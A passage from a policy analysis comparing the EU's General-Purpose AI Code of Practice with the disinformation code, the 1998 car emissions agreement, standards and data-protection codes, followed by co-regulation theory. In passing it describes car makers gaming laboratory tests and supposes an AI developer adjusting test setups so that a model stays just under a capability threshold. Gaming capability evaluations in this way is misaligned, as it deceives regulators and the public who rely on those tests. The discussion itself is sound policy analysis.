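| TikTok | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The true number of high ratings may be three, because TikTok's work on media literacy is rated "high" in the summary but "partial" in the detailed chapter. Botan and Meyer caution readers to consider the risk profile of Microsoft's services when interpreting its poor result.

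These ratings mainly measure how complete and verifiable the companies' reports were, so a platform that did good work but described it badly would score low. To judge effectiveness, EDMO surveyed 91 media literacy experts, researchers and fact-checkers from 25 countries between December 2024 and February 2025. The two methods sometimes gave opposite results. TikTok had the best ratings for its reports, but the experts considered its support for fact-checkers very poor. Meta's reports were only partly satisfactory, yet the experts rated its support for fact-checkers good and its support for researchers excellent.

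Only 21 to 41 people gave valid answers on each subject in the survey, and they reported just one collaboration with LinkedIn, compared with 37 with Facebook. Many respondents work with the platforms or would like to, so they have a stake in how much support platforms provide. A peer-reviewed article, *Accountability in name only*, calls cooperation with fact-checkers "more performative than substantive". It evidently draws on the same survey, since it cites EDMO's report for details and counts the same 50 fact-checking agreements. It is therefore weaker support for EDMO's findings than a separate study would be.

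Evidence from 2026 comes mostly from fact-checkers. *The Great Retreat* (2026), by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), covers only Meta's and TikTok's reports for the first half of 2025, because Google Search, YouTube, Bing and LinkedIn had left the fact-checking chapter. The network's members benefit when platforms pay for fact-checking, so its criticism of the departures is hardly neutral. But it also cites TikTok's own report, which shows that users who appealed against the removal of a video under the platform's election rules won 83.1% of the time. Either TikTok's moderators remove too much or their first decisions are flawed in some other way. Outsiders could not have raised this question if TikTok had not published the figure.

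The platforms have since filed two sets of reports under the DSA, in March and September 2026. Medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026) notes that companies still do not measure their work uniformly. Meta reported removing 5,455,002 advertisements from Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026. It attributed 67,225 of these removals, or 1.2%, to its rules on misinformation and inauthentic behaviour. Neither number measures how many misleading advertisements Meta missed or how many people saw them.

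None of this establishes whether the code has reduced disinformation, which the structural indicators were supposed to show. The network cites a study by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and partners, who measured misinformation in posts on public-interest topics in four EU countries. The share was about 20% on TikTok, 13% on Facebook, 11% on X, 8% on YouTube and Instagram, and 2% on LinkedIn. X had left the code but had a lower share than TikTok and Facebook, which had signed many more measures than LinkedIn. The platforms attract different users and content, so these figures don't show that signing makes things worse. Repeated measurements on the same platforms would be much more informative than a comparison between them.

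After a full year of reports under the DSA, the Commission plans to discuss the commitments with the large platforms, but by September it had not set a date.

### The two codes compared

| | Disinformation code | AI Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | Platforms and advertising associations in 2018; a wider group of signatories in 2022 | Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office |
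| Law behind it at signature | None specific to disinformation in 2018; the DSA was not yet in force in June 2022 | AI Act in force; duties applied from August 2025 and fines from August 2026 |
| What companies can sign | Individual measures | Whole chapters |
| What signing earns | Full adherence may count as risk mitigation under the DSA | Evidence of compliance, simpler supervision and possibly a lower fine |
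| Presumption of conformity | No | No |
| Performance indicators | Yes, since 2022, but with gaps in the data | None |
| Audit | Independent and annual for very large platforms since July 2025 | No general duty; outside evaluators test some models |
| Outside monitoring | Public reports; Task-force with regulators, researchers and fact-checkers | Reports to the AI Office, with public summaries at most; Taskforce of signatories |
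| Cost of leaving | DSA duties remain; the platform must justify its own measures, and an unexplained refusal may count against it | AI Act duties remain; the provider must justify its own measures and can expect more questions |

### Which lessons transfer

The platforms' retreat from the disinformation code in January 2025 is a poor guide to whether AI companies will leave the Code. They had signed long lists of measures when breaking them had few consequences, and reconsidered when they faced audits. AI providers already knew about the binding duties and the fines when they signed. The nearest equivalent to the disinformation code's conversion came on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine AI providers, and the largest signatories were still listed that autumn. The review due in 2027 is a better parallel. If it adds an audit or more precise commitments, providers can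 compare the new burden with the old one, as the platforms did.

Signatories of the AI code will have fewer ways to retreat quietly. LinkedIn could drop every fact-checking measure and still call itself a signatory of the disinformation code. An AI company can drop outside evaluation only by refusing the whole Safety and Security chapter, as Meta did, and that refusal is public. The disadvantage is that a company with one serious objection may abandon many commitments it would otherwise have kept. A company that stays can also do less by interpreting words like "appropriate" loosely, which would be harder to notice than a shorter list of measures.

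The Commission has a stronger fallback than it had for disinformation in 2018, because the AI Act also binds companies that don't sign the code. Rules on disinformation also restrict how people spread lawful speech, so a platform can present its withdrawal from the disinformation code as a defence of free expression. An AI company would struggle to use that argument to justify withdrawing from a commitment to protect its model from theft.

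The precedent supports both sides of the debate over indicators. Platforms had to report detailed numbers from 2023 and often left them out or supplied figures that were of little use for judging results. But EDMO could document those gaps only because the disinformation code listed what each company should report and the reports were public. Nobody outside the AI Office could review the AI Code in the same way, because providers send their reports to the office in confidence.

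Some service-level indicators would be easy to adapt. Signatories could publish how many days outside evaluators had with a model, how long the company took to report each serious incident, and how often it postponed a release because of a test result. Structural indicators are much harder to adapt. Researchers can sample posts every month and count the false ones, but AI-enabled pandemics would be too rare to track this way, and a year without one is little evidence of whether the safeguards work. AI-enabled cyberattacks are more frequent, so measuring their prevalence might be feasible.

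The failure to find an independent reviewer in 2018 is a more direct warning, because the AI Code excuses signatories from outside evaluation if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Its conditions are stricter than those of 2018, but companies must still find the evaluator themselves. If several signatories reported that they had found no one, the AI Office would do better to maintain a list of qualified evaluators than to accept each explanation separately.

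Outside evaluators test what a model can do, whereas an annual audit could check whether the company followed its own Framework, kept records of its decisions and gave its risk staff the resources it had promised. The AI Office's safety unit is small and could benefit from this help. The auditor would need definite criteria, however, and LinkedIn's objection to vague terms applies even more to a safety margin that only has to be "appropriate". If the auditor used each company's own benchmarks, as under the DSA, Halden AI and its more lenient competitor could both pass.

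## Other European codes, standards and agreements

Platforms that signed the disinformation code could largely choose how to measure their success. Europe's car makers, by contrast, accepted a single public numerical target in 1998, so anyone could check ten years later whether they had met it.

### The car makers' agreement of 1998

In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. This was about a quarter below the 1995 market average of 186 grams. Governments wanted to reach 120 grams by 2010 at the latest. According to the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998), taxes and fuel-economy labels were supposed to close the gap.

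The European Parliament objected to the idea and called for legal limits. The Commission preferred to try the agreement first, but warned that it would consider binding rules if the industry broke its promise, and that it would review the agreement if average emissions missed an intermediate target range in 2003. ACEA assumed that nobody would impose new limits on fuel consumption while it kept its promise.

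Member states were to supply the data, so the Commission did not have to rely on the industry's own figures. The weak point was the target, which applied to the association as a whole. Eleven manufacturers had agreed to "make every endeavour" to contribute, but none had a target of its own. A company could keep selling heavy cars and hope its competitors would make up the difference.

Japanese and Korean manufacturers made the same promise for 2009. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the results in grams per kilometre:

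| Manufacturers | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 | 140 by 2008 |
| Japanese | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 | 140 by 2009 |
| Korean | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 | 140 by 2009 |

The European makers missed their target by 12 grams. They had cut emissions by 6.7 grams between 2000 and 2003 but by only 2.8 grams in the following three years. The Japanese and Korean makers came within 3 grams of theirs, though the Commission attributes part of the drop in 2009 to the financial crisis. It is unclear how much of the earlier progress the agreement caused, since fuel prices and car taxes also affect which cars people buy.

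The campaign group Transport & Environment argues in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that the failure of the voluntary commitments was obvious by 2006 and inspired the binding targets that followed. The Commission announced those targets in February 2007. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), the average for new cars had to fall to 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015. Each manufacturer got its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay for exceeding it, whereas nobody had paid for missing the old voluntary target. The European Commission (2009) noted that the regulation had superseded the voluntary commitments and that progress towards them no longer needed monitoring.

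### How car makers met the binding target

*Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2020) compared technical progress before and after the 2007 announcement. The earlier period almost coincides with the voluntary agreement, so the comparison is a rough test of what a credible law adds to a promise. Under the new rules, a manufacturer with average emissions of 146 grams, the market average in 2007, would have owed €1,280 per car. After the announcement, official emissions began to improve about twice as fast, and all the large manufacturers in the study reached their targets by 2014.

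Reynaert estimated from the fuel records of thousands of drivers that only 30% of the extra progress occurred on the road. The rest came from gaming the laboratory test. Manufacturers could prepare one "golden vehicle" with tape, special tyres and software that ran the engine differently during the test. In his simulation, the regulation reduced actual emissions by 5% instead of the intended 18%.

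The European Court of Auditors reached a similar conclusion in *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024). Laboratory emissions from new cars fell by 16% between 2009 and 2019, but on-road emissions fell by less than 7%. On-road emissions began to drop steadily only from 2020, when a stricter target took effect and many more people bought electric cars. By then the EU had also introduced a more realistic laboratory test, and since 2021 new cars have had to carry a meter that records how much fuel they use.

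The agreement is good evidence for putting a measurable goal in a voluntary text. Without the target of 140, the manufacturers could have presented 152 as a success. It is weaker evidence for keeping legislation in reserve, because 17 years passed between the promise and a fully binding limit. The AI Office is in a better position, since binding duties and fines already apply to providers.

Such gaming matters most for proposals to replace AI companies' own thresholds with an official one. If Halden AI could not sell a model that solved 50 cyber challenges, it would have a strong incentive to look for a test setup in which the model solved 49. The Code's rules on elicitation and outside evaluators should make this harder. But the car makers' test also had rules, and officials needed data from real driving to see how badly it had failed. The closest equivalent to that data for AI is information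 on how models behave after release, which signatories must collect but don't have to publish.

### Harmonised standards and the wait for them

Since the 1980s, EU legislators have often set only the essential safety requirements for products such as toys and machinery and left the technical details to European standards bodies. Companies supply much of the expertise for these standards, and products that meet them receive a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements.

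*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* describes how the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC work. The Commission sends them a request that names the legal provisions and sets target dates. For AI, a joint committee, JTC 21, then prepares drafts with experts from national delegations. National standards bodies comment on the drafts and vote on them, and the Commission decides whether to cite the final text.

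This procedure produces texts that many countries and companies can accept, but it is slow. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the standards meant to support them were late. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models relied on a code instead of standards and began on schedule.

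Civil society organisations have long complained that they have too little influence on standards. EU law gives some European consumer, environmental and trade union organisations funding and access to the committees, but only the national bodies can vote. Drafting can also take years of specialist work, which a large company can afford more easily than a consumer group. Participants who couldn't unmute themselves in the AI Code's plenary found it frustrating, but any eligible group could at least send written comments directly to the drafters.

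A standard for general-purpose models would replace the Code, but one is unlikely before August 2027, and the record of standards for high-risk systems suggests it will take longer. There will probably be no competing standard when the Code has its first review.

AI is also difficult to standardise. The same model can give different answers to the same question, so laboratories would have to agree on how much variation is acceptable before they could compare results. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* argues that a general AI standard can prescribe methods and records but not performance thresholds, because a tolerable error rate in content moderation could be unacceptable in medicine. The paper would leave thresholds to separate documents for each sector.

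That solution works less well for a general-purpose model, which its provider sells to every sector. Standard-setters could write thresholds for each type of risk instead, but they would face the same lack of knowledge as the Code's drafters. They may well reach the same compromise, in which the standard sets the procedure and companies choose the thresholds. The public would then be worse off than under the Code, because companies would keep that freedom and also gain a presumption of conformity.

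A standard could still improve how signatories measure risk. For example, it could require them to report how much scores vary between runs, or to provide a test environment where outsiders can repeat an evaluation. The AI Office could add both requirements to the Code without waiting for a standard.

### Data-protection codes and their monitoring bodies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has its own system of voluntary codes. Under Article 40, an association that represents companies can write a code on how its sector should apply the law, and a data protection authority decides whether to approve it. Under Article 41, an accredited body monitors the private companies that join. This body must be expert and independent, and it must act against members that break the code, excluding them if necessary.

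The EU Cloud Code of Conduct covers companies that store and process other organisations' data. The project began in 2012 under the Commission, which handed it to the industry in 2017. Six companies, including IBM, Oracle, SAP and Alibaba Cloud, founded the assembly that runs the code. They submitted a text to the Belgian data protection authority in 2019 and received approval in May 2021. The process took nine years, compared with less than one for the AI Code.

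An organisation called SCOPE Europe monitors the members. It assesses each cloud service before admitting it and again every year, and a justified complaint or a press report can lead to an extra review. The reviewers work from a catalogue that turns the code's requirements into specific controls, many of which match international security standards. Companies can choose among three levels of compliance, which have the same requirements but differ in the evidence SCOPE Europe examines. A public register lists every approved service with its level and a report.

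A hospital choosing a cloud provider can look up whether an outside body has reviewed the service this year. The AI Code has no comparable review, so a hospital choosing an AI model can find out whether the developer signed the Code, but not whether anyone has checked that the developer keeps its commitments.

The cloud arrangement also has weaknesses. SCOPE Europe acts as both the monitor and the secretariat of the companies' assembly, and members pay fees, so it has an interest in keeping members. Being listed in the register shows that a service passed its review, but finding out whether personal data are safer as a result would require comparing members with similar companies outside the code. Updates are also slow. The assembly started work on an additional module for international transfers after the Court of Justice struck down a data-transfer arrangement with the United States in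 2020, and the module was still unfinished in 2026.

A monitoring body for the AI Code would have the same limits as an annual audit. It could check encryption and deadlines, but not whether a safety margin was large enough. Its independence would also be harder to protect than in the cloud industry, because perhaps seven signatories have models with systemic risk, and a monitor funded by their fees could hardly afford to lose one.

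### The code on AI-generated content

The AI Office has already used its drafting method again, for a code on the transparency of AI-generated content. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Deployers (organisations that use such systems professionally) must label deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that six independent experts appointed by the Office led the drafting of the code on these duties, with 187 participants and three rounds of consultation. The process began in September 2025, and the text came out on 10 June 2026.

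Companies can sign the section for providers, the section for deployers, or both, but they cannot pick individual commitments. The Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate, and it has much the same legal effect as the General-Purpose AI Code.

Many more organisations joined this code than the general-purpose Code. The first list of signatories, published at the start of August 2026, had over 180 names. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) counted 266. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and a county council in Transylvania. The general-purpose Code started with 26 signatories, according to Euronews, and had 22 in September 2026.

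Meta signed too, although it had refused every chapter of the general-purpose Code. Lighter duties explain the difference better than milder penalties, since the maximum fines are the same in both fields. A provider has to build marking into its products, which takes engineering work, but it does not have to justify releasing a model or let outsiders test a version without safeguards. Deployers often have even less to do. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for an exception to the labelling duty.

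The drafters also separated the measures that the Act requires from those that are purely voluntary. This partly answers Meta's objection that the general-purpose Code went beyond the Act. The reviewers of the general-purpose Code could do the same in 2027, though they would have to decide which parts of the safety chapter Article 55 requires.

Companies may also gain more from signing the transparency code than from signing the general-purpose AI code. National authorities enforce Article 50, so a company that does not sign may have to defend its methods to several of them, whereas providers of general-purpose models deal only with the European Commission. The Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) promises signatories that they can rely on the code whichever authority is responsible.

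The 266 signatories can be only a small fraction of the very large number of organisations in the EU that publish AI-generated content. Fourteen of them are local offices of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media, that signed separately. The general-purpose Code has far fewer signatories, but they include about two thirds of the developers likely to have models with systemic risk, so its coverage is much better where the potential harm is greatest.

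It is too early to judge compliance with the newer code, because systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to adapt. But outsiders will find compliance easier to check than with the safety chapter, because anyone with a suitable detector can generate an image with a signatory's product and see whether it carries a mark.

### Features that recur

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Who monitors | Result so far |
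|---|---|---|---|
| Car makers' agreement | Average official emissions | Commission, with member states' data | European makers missed the target, and binding rules followed |
| Harmonised standards | Published technical requirements | Public authorities, sometimes with outside assessors | Established for products, late for AI |
| EU Cloud Code of Conduct | Register and report for each service | Accredited monitoring body | Annual reviews, but no measured effect on data protection |
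| Code on AI-generated content | Marks and labels on content | National authorities | Wide membership, compliance not yet known |

The arrangements worked best where the text was specific and someone other than the companies held the evidence. The car agreement failed, but national data showed the failure and helped to justify a law. The cloud code's controls are specific enough for a reviewer to reach a conclusion about each service every year. The safety chapter meets these conditions for security measures and reporting deadlines, but not for the decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

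Results were poor where responsibility was collective, as in the car agreement, or where companies could prepare specially for the test. The Code avoids the first problem because each signatory makes its own commitments, but it is more vulnerable to the second because companies run most of the tests themselves. Seeking consensus among many parties also coincided with long delays in both AI standards and the cloud industry, which supports the AI Office's decision to let a few appointed experts write the text.

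These conclusions are tentative. The four arrangements differ in period, industry and legal background, so nobody can isolate the effect of a single feature such as a monitoring body. Only the car case has a measured outcome over many years, and even there fuel prices, taxes and a recession affected the figures. The evidence on the other three covers how many organisations take part and how the procedures work, but not whether products became safer because companies followed a code or a standard.

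## What co-regulation theory predicts for the Code

European car makers accepted a voluntary target in 1998 while the Commission held legislation in reserve. Political scientists say that companies in this position negotiate in the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning they seek an agreement because the state could otherwise impose a decision. Much of co-regulation theory builds on this idea. It explains fairly well why most large AI developers signed the Code, but gives less reason to expect them to follow the vaguer parts of the safety chapter.

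### Why a possible command helps negotiation

In *Die Handlungsfähigkeit des Staates am Ende des zwanzigsten Jahrhunderts*, Scharpf (1991) asked how much a modern state can still achieve when it depends on other countries and on industries with their own logic. He judged both command and negotiation by whether the winners from a measure would gain enough to compensate the losers in full.

A government with the power to overrule everyone could in principle carry out every measure that passes this test, but only if it pursued the common good instead of its own advantage and had authority over all the causes of a problem. Negotiators can reach the same result even if they are selfish, because the winners can pay the losers to agree. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument, which assumes that bargaining has no transaction costs and doesn't cover how the parties divide the gains.

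Real bargaining is slow and expensive. The parties have to exchange information to find the best solution, but each can get a larger share of the benefits by bluffing and making threats. Talks therefore drag on, fail or produce a poor compromise.

Agreement is easier to reach when a public authority could impose a rule instead. The authority may prefer to negotiate because it lacks information or wants to avoid a political fight, but the other parties can't be sure that it won't decide alone. A company that holds out risks an imposed rule, so it has less to gain from stubbornness and more from constructive proposals. According to Scharpf, this works even when the imposed rule would be worse for everyone.

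The essay is mostly theoretical, but a note gives one example. When governments in the European Community's Council of Ministers gained the power to outvote one another, they still decided unanimously but eventually negotiated faster.

Scharpf also noted that a voluntary agreement can rarely take much from one group and give it to another, because selfish parties don't consent to a loss, whereas a state that decides by majority can impose one. In *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen* (1993), he added that negotiators are more likely to avoid harming outsiders if they work within a hierarchy or a lasting network of relationships. The AI providers that met the Code's chairs had little commercial reason to speak for the future victims of a cyberattack, but the duties in the AI Act gave them a legal reason.

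### When threats work and when they fail

Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, points out that the more easily a government can impose rules, the more willing companies are to cooperate, but the less the government needs their cooperation. A credible threat to impose rules also discourages companies from breaking an agreement later. Industry associations can seldom do this themselves because they have few ways to punish members that free-ride.

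In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied voluntary environmental agreements by European industries and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. But the disinformation code has shown that it is easier to get companies to join a code than to get them to comply with it.

Meyer describes a case that fits the theory badly. Companies in intermodal transport, which moves goods by a combination of road, rail and water, failed to regulate themselves even though the Commission's threat to legislate seemed very credible and the EU institutions had a fairly high degree of control over the process. One case doesn't refute the theory, but it shows that a credible threat is not always enough. AI companies might fail simply because they don't know how to carry out the Code's measures, however much they fear a fine.

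Voluntary rules can also succeed without much threat of imposed rules. Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, argue that other pressures can replace that threat where governments are too weak to enforce rules. Börzel's candidates include outside powers, markets and traditional communities. For AI providers, the nearest equivalent might be a bank or hospital that buys models only from companies that follow the Code. If enough large customers did this, a provider would have a reason to adhere even if the AI Office never fined anyone. But Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, cautions that states contribute more to such arrangements than just the threat of imposing rules.

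*The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes that EU officials long regarded codes as an inadequate substitute for law in internet policy, while Britain had a longer tradition of using them. The 2016 code on illegal hate speech was an early experiment, and the Digital Services Act later made codes a normal part of platform regulation. The article's main argument for co-regulation is that companies can adapt a general duty to a particular product, which reduces legal uncertainty in fields that change quickly.

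In most of these cases, companies were trying to avoid a future law. AI providers already have binding duties, so the Commission only has to persuade them that it will enforce the law.

### When adherence pays: an illustrative calculation

In the simplest version of the theory, a company follows the Code if doing so costs less than the alternative:

cost of adherence < (probability of a fine × size of the fine) + cost of extra scrutiny

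All the figures below are invented. Suppose Halden AI has an annual turnover of €2 billion, so the maximum fine is €60 million. Implementing the whole safety chapter costs €9 million a year, including outside evaluators, security staff and delayed releases. If Halden instead refused to sign and took no equivalent measures, it would spend an extra €3 million a year answering the AI Office's questions and risk the maximum fine.

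| Yearly probability of a fine | Expected fine | Expected fine plus extra scrutiny | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | €15 million | €18 million | Adhere |
| 15% | €9 million | €12 million | Adhere |
| 10% | €6 million | €9 million | No difference |
| 5% | €3 million | €6 million | Refuse |
| 1% | €0.6 million | €3.6 million | Refuse |

The break-even point is 10%, because adherence costs €6 million more than the extra scrutiny, and €6 million is a tenth of the fine.

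If the AI Office has a 40% chance of noticing the failure, a 50% chance of acting on it and a 75% chance of winning in court, the probability of a fine is 15%, and Halden adheres. If the Office loses half its specialists and its chance of noticing falls to 20%, the probability of a fine falls to 7.5%. The expected cost of refusal would then be €7.5 million, less than the cost of adherence, even though the maximum fine is the same.

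Extra scrutiny of non-signatories matters most when fines are unlikely. If the AI Office treated signatories and non-signatories alike, Halden would adhere only if the probability of a fine exceeded 15%. If answering questions cost a non-signatory more than €9 million a year, Halden would adhere even with no chance of a fine. The Office can therefore make adherence more attractive without winning any court cases, provided that it asks non-signatories harder questions.

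A very large company has a stronger incentive to adhere, at least on paper. With a turnover of €300 billion, it could be fined up to €9 billion. Even if adherence cost it €90 million a year, a 1% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to justify the expense. But the Commission might impose a much smaller fine. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the company would adhere only if the chance of being fined were about 10% or higher.

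A more tempting option for companies is to sign the Code and interpret it loosely. Halden might spend €4 million on a thin risk assessment and avoid the extra scrutiny. It would be hard to prove that its safety margin was not "appropriate", so the chance of a fine might be only 5%. The total expected cost would be €7 million, compared with €9 million for full adherence. Loose interpretation remains cheaper until the chance of a fine exceeds about 8%. A moderate threat of fines can therefore lead many companies to sign without changing their behaviour much.

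Real companies can't calculate this precisely because they don't know the probability of a fine. Some executives also care about safety for its own sake. The Commission can withdraw a model from the market, which might cost the company more than any fine. A company that refuses to sign may still pay for safeguards as good as a signatory's. It then has much less reason to fear a penalty, so refusal alone is not evidence of poor safety.

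### The capacity paradox

Regulators often turn to co-regulation because companies know more than they do. But companies have little to fear from a regulator that can't tell a careful risk assessment from a careless one. More generally, Börzel argues that weaker governments need more help from private parties, but that this help is less likely to serve the public. A weak government may give in to the companies' pressure or lack the knowledge to judge which policies are in the public interest. It also can't take over a task that the companies perform badly.

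Börzel was concerned mainly with states that struggle to enforce their own laws, and although the EU is not one of them, part of the analysis still applies. A credible threat requires resources, efficient administration and enough independence to make unpopular decisions. The Commission has the legal authority, but it has fewer AI safety specialists than the Code's chairs wanted, and the US government is testing its independence. Prović likewise argued in 2025 that the Code's success would depend on the AI Office's expertise and on the political will to resist American pressure. Prović works at the Office, and so has both relevant knowledge and a stake in the question.

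The paradox is most serious for the decisions the Code leaves to providers, such as thresholds and safety margins. It matters less for reporting deadlines, because any official can see that an incident report is four weeks late.

One remedy is to hire people who have worked in AI. Prović recommends following the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruited directly from technology companies and leading research institutions. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a paper from the European Policy Centre think tank, puts the institute's staff at 250 and also calls for the AI Office to recruit more technical experts.

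The Office can also learn from the signatories. Each company knows its own models best, but only the Office receives Model Reports from several competitors and can compare how they assess the same risk. Prović expects these reports and the incident logs to provide a more detailed record of how companies manage risk. If that happens, the Code could gradually give the Office the knowledge it lacked at the start. However, companies supply most of this information themselves, and those with the most serious problems have the strongest incentive to conceal them.

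Co-regulation may suit a regulator best while it is still learning because, by Börzel's logic, a government that gains expertise has less reason to share power. If the Code succeeds, officials who have read fifty Model Reports might want to set minimum safety margins themselves, and they would have a much better case for doing so than the drafters had in 2025.

### Five predictions

The theory and the calculation lead to five predictions about the Code. The last column names evidence that would help settle each one.

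| Prediction | Verdict in December 2026 | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The companies with the most to lose will sign | Supported, with one exception | Whether large signatories stay after the 2027 review |
| Companies will meet procedural duties better than they set their own thresholds | Untested | Figures on late, incomplete and disputed Model Reports |
| Adherence will weaken if the threat does | Untested | The quality of reports before and after a change in enforcement |
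| Refusers will fare no worse unless they face more scrutiny | Supported so far | How the Commission treats a signatory and a non-signatory with the same failing |
| Rules that shift costs from one group to another will be the weakest | Supported | Whether companies accept stricter copyright measures |

Co-regulation theory predicts that companies with more revenue at stake in Europe will be more likely to sign the Code. About two thirds of the developers likely to have models with systemic risk have signed the safety chapter. The Chinese developers that have not signed probably have less European revenue to lose.

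Meta is the exception. It has a large European business and a very high turnover, so by the simple calculation it should have signed. It may have considered its own measures adequate or enforcement unlikely.

Many companies may have signed the Code because following it added little burden, rather than because the threat worked. Prović notes that the Code builds on principles that governments and companies had already accepted through the G7 and at the AI summit in Seoul. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

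**Procedures and thresholds.** Theory suggests that companies will meet deadlines but set lenient thresholds, because a missed deadline is obvious to both the company and the AI Office, while a lenient threshold is easier to defend. Platforms behaved similarly under the disinformation code, mostly keeping their commitments to attend meetings but cutting those on fact-checking.

The known AI cases are less clear. Some providers missed even the simple duty to publish a training-data summary. The dispute over OpenAI's unreported RubyGems incident is about whether it was "serious", which is a matter of judgment. Outsiders can't make the comparison without access to the Model Reports.

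**A weaker threat.** The threat of enforcement has grown since the Commission gained the power to fine providers, so nobody has yet observed what happens when it weakens. The theory suggests that the stronger threat should have improved Model Reports around August 2026, which the AI Office could check. The number of signatories fell from 26 to 22 between the Code's launch and September 2026. This fall is contrary to the theory, but the reasons are not public and the largest signatories stayed.

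The disinformation code complicates this, because platforms cut their commitments as audits approached. Companies promise less when they can be penalised for breaking their promises, but the AI Act's penalties are for breaking the law, and these make refusal more expensive. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* proposed preserving this distinction by exempting extra voluntary commitments from enforcement, or by giving companies a safe harbour for good-faith efforts to keep them.

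**Treatment of non-signatories.** The Commission has not fined any provider. It has sent questions to non-signatories, but its best-documented inquiry concerns two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also spared some companies with which it was already in close dialogue, so cooperation may matter more than signing the Code.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* warned of "strategic non-signatories", which stay out because they expect the regulator to first pursue companies that signed and broke their promises. It suggested giving the Code general validity as a possible remedy, but the Commission no longer has that power and must rely mainly on closer questioning of non-signatories. After four months of enforcement, there is no public sign that refusing to sign has seriously disadvantaged any company, which is consistent with the prediction but only weak evidence for it.

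**Shifting costs between groups.** Scharpf's argument implies that developers would not voluntarily accept stricter copyright rules, because they would have to pay for checks and licences that mainly benefit authors and publishers. The duty to check third-party datasets disappeared during drafting, and xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the copyright chapter. Torchio and Goodger add that the final copyright measures mostly concern web crawling and leave out other sources, such as content users post on platforms. This evidence is weaker than a successful forecast would be, because anyone who derives the prediction from Scharpf today already knows what happened.

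None of the five predictions has clearly failed, but so little information is public that most of them could hardly have failed yet.

### Legitimacy without a vote on the detail

Even if every provider followed the Code, one could still ask whether thirteen appointed experts should have decided what it requires. Parliament and the Council voted on the general duties in the AI Act, but not on the Code.

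Senden (2005) asks when soft law, meaning official rules without binding force, allows one EU institution to bypass the powers of the others. Parliament and the Council authorised a code in Article 56, so the Commission did not simply bypass them, but the resulting division of powers is odd. If the Commission wants to change the compute threshold for systemic risk, it must adopt a delegated act, which either Parliament or the Council can block. Parliament has no veto if the AI Office revises the Code's list of risks that every provider must assess, even though that change could easily matter more to the public.

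Defenders of the process can point to the experts' knowledge and independence. Prović cites surveys in which 82% of US voters said that technology executives can't regulate themselves and 63% thought that regulators don't understand new technologies well enough. A majority wanted universities, ethicists and civil society to help set standards for AI. These are American opinions, and people can want experts involved without accepting their decisions. The chairs' expertise qualified them well to judge how long a proper evaluation takes, but it gave them much less authority to decide whether large-scale discrimination should be on the compulsory list.

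Public consultation corrects this only in part. Torchio and Goodger think the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully, but experts in the working groups reported a marked loss of transparency from around the third draft. That loss, together with late concessions to industry, led to accusations of regulatory capture. Prović warns that such consultations can become tokenism, in which participants speak but have no real influence. Voters also can't remove a chair who ignored their concerns, whereas they can remove a member of Parliament.

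Official approval links the Code to elected institutions, because the Commission answers to Parliament, which can dismiss it. However, the Commission was assessing the result of its own process, and it had to decide only whether the Code covered the duties in the Act, not whether the political choices in the Code were right.

Technical standards would not necessarily be more legitimate. Marsden and Cantero Gamito, in *Artificial Intelligence Co-regulation*, examine the role of standards in the AI Act and leave open whether the result is co-regulation. Their caution seems justified. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the EU had never used harmonised standards to certify compliance with fundamental rights. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, doubts that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy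 to interpret those rights.

Standards do have one advantage over codes. Torchio and Goodger note that a 2012 regulation governs how European standards bodies work, while no EU legislation sets out how to develop a code of practice. The Commission therefore had wide discretion over who could attend each meeting and see each draft. Torchio and Goodger recommend written guidelines for future codes, with rules on transparency and fair representation. Such guidelines would be easy to adopt and would address many of the complaints about access.

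A fair comparison for the Code is the real European Parliament, whose members would not have understood every technical detail and would also have relied on experts and heard from lobbyists. Scharpf warned in 1991 that people overestimate politicians' control over events and then regard every negotiation as a democratic failure. He also admitted that nobody had a good theory of accountability for negotiated decisions.

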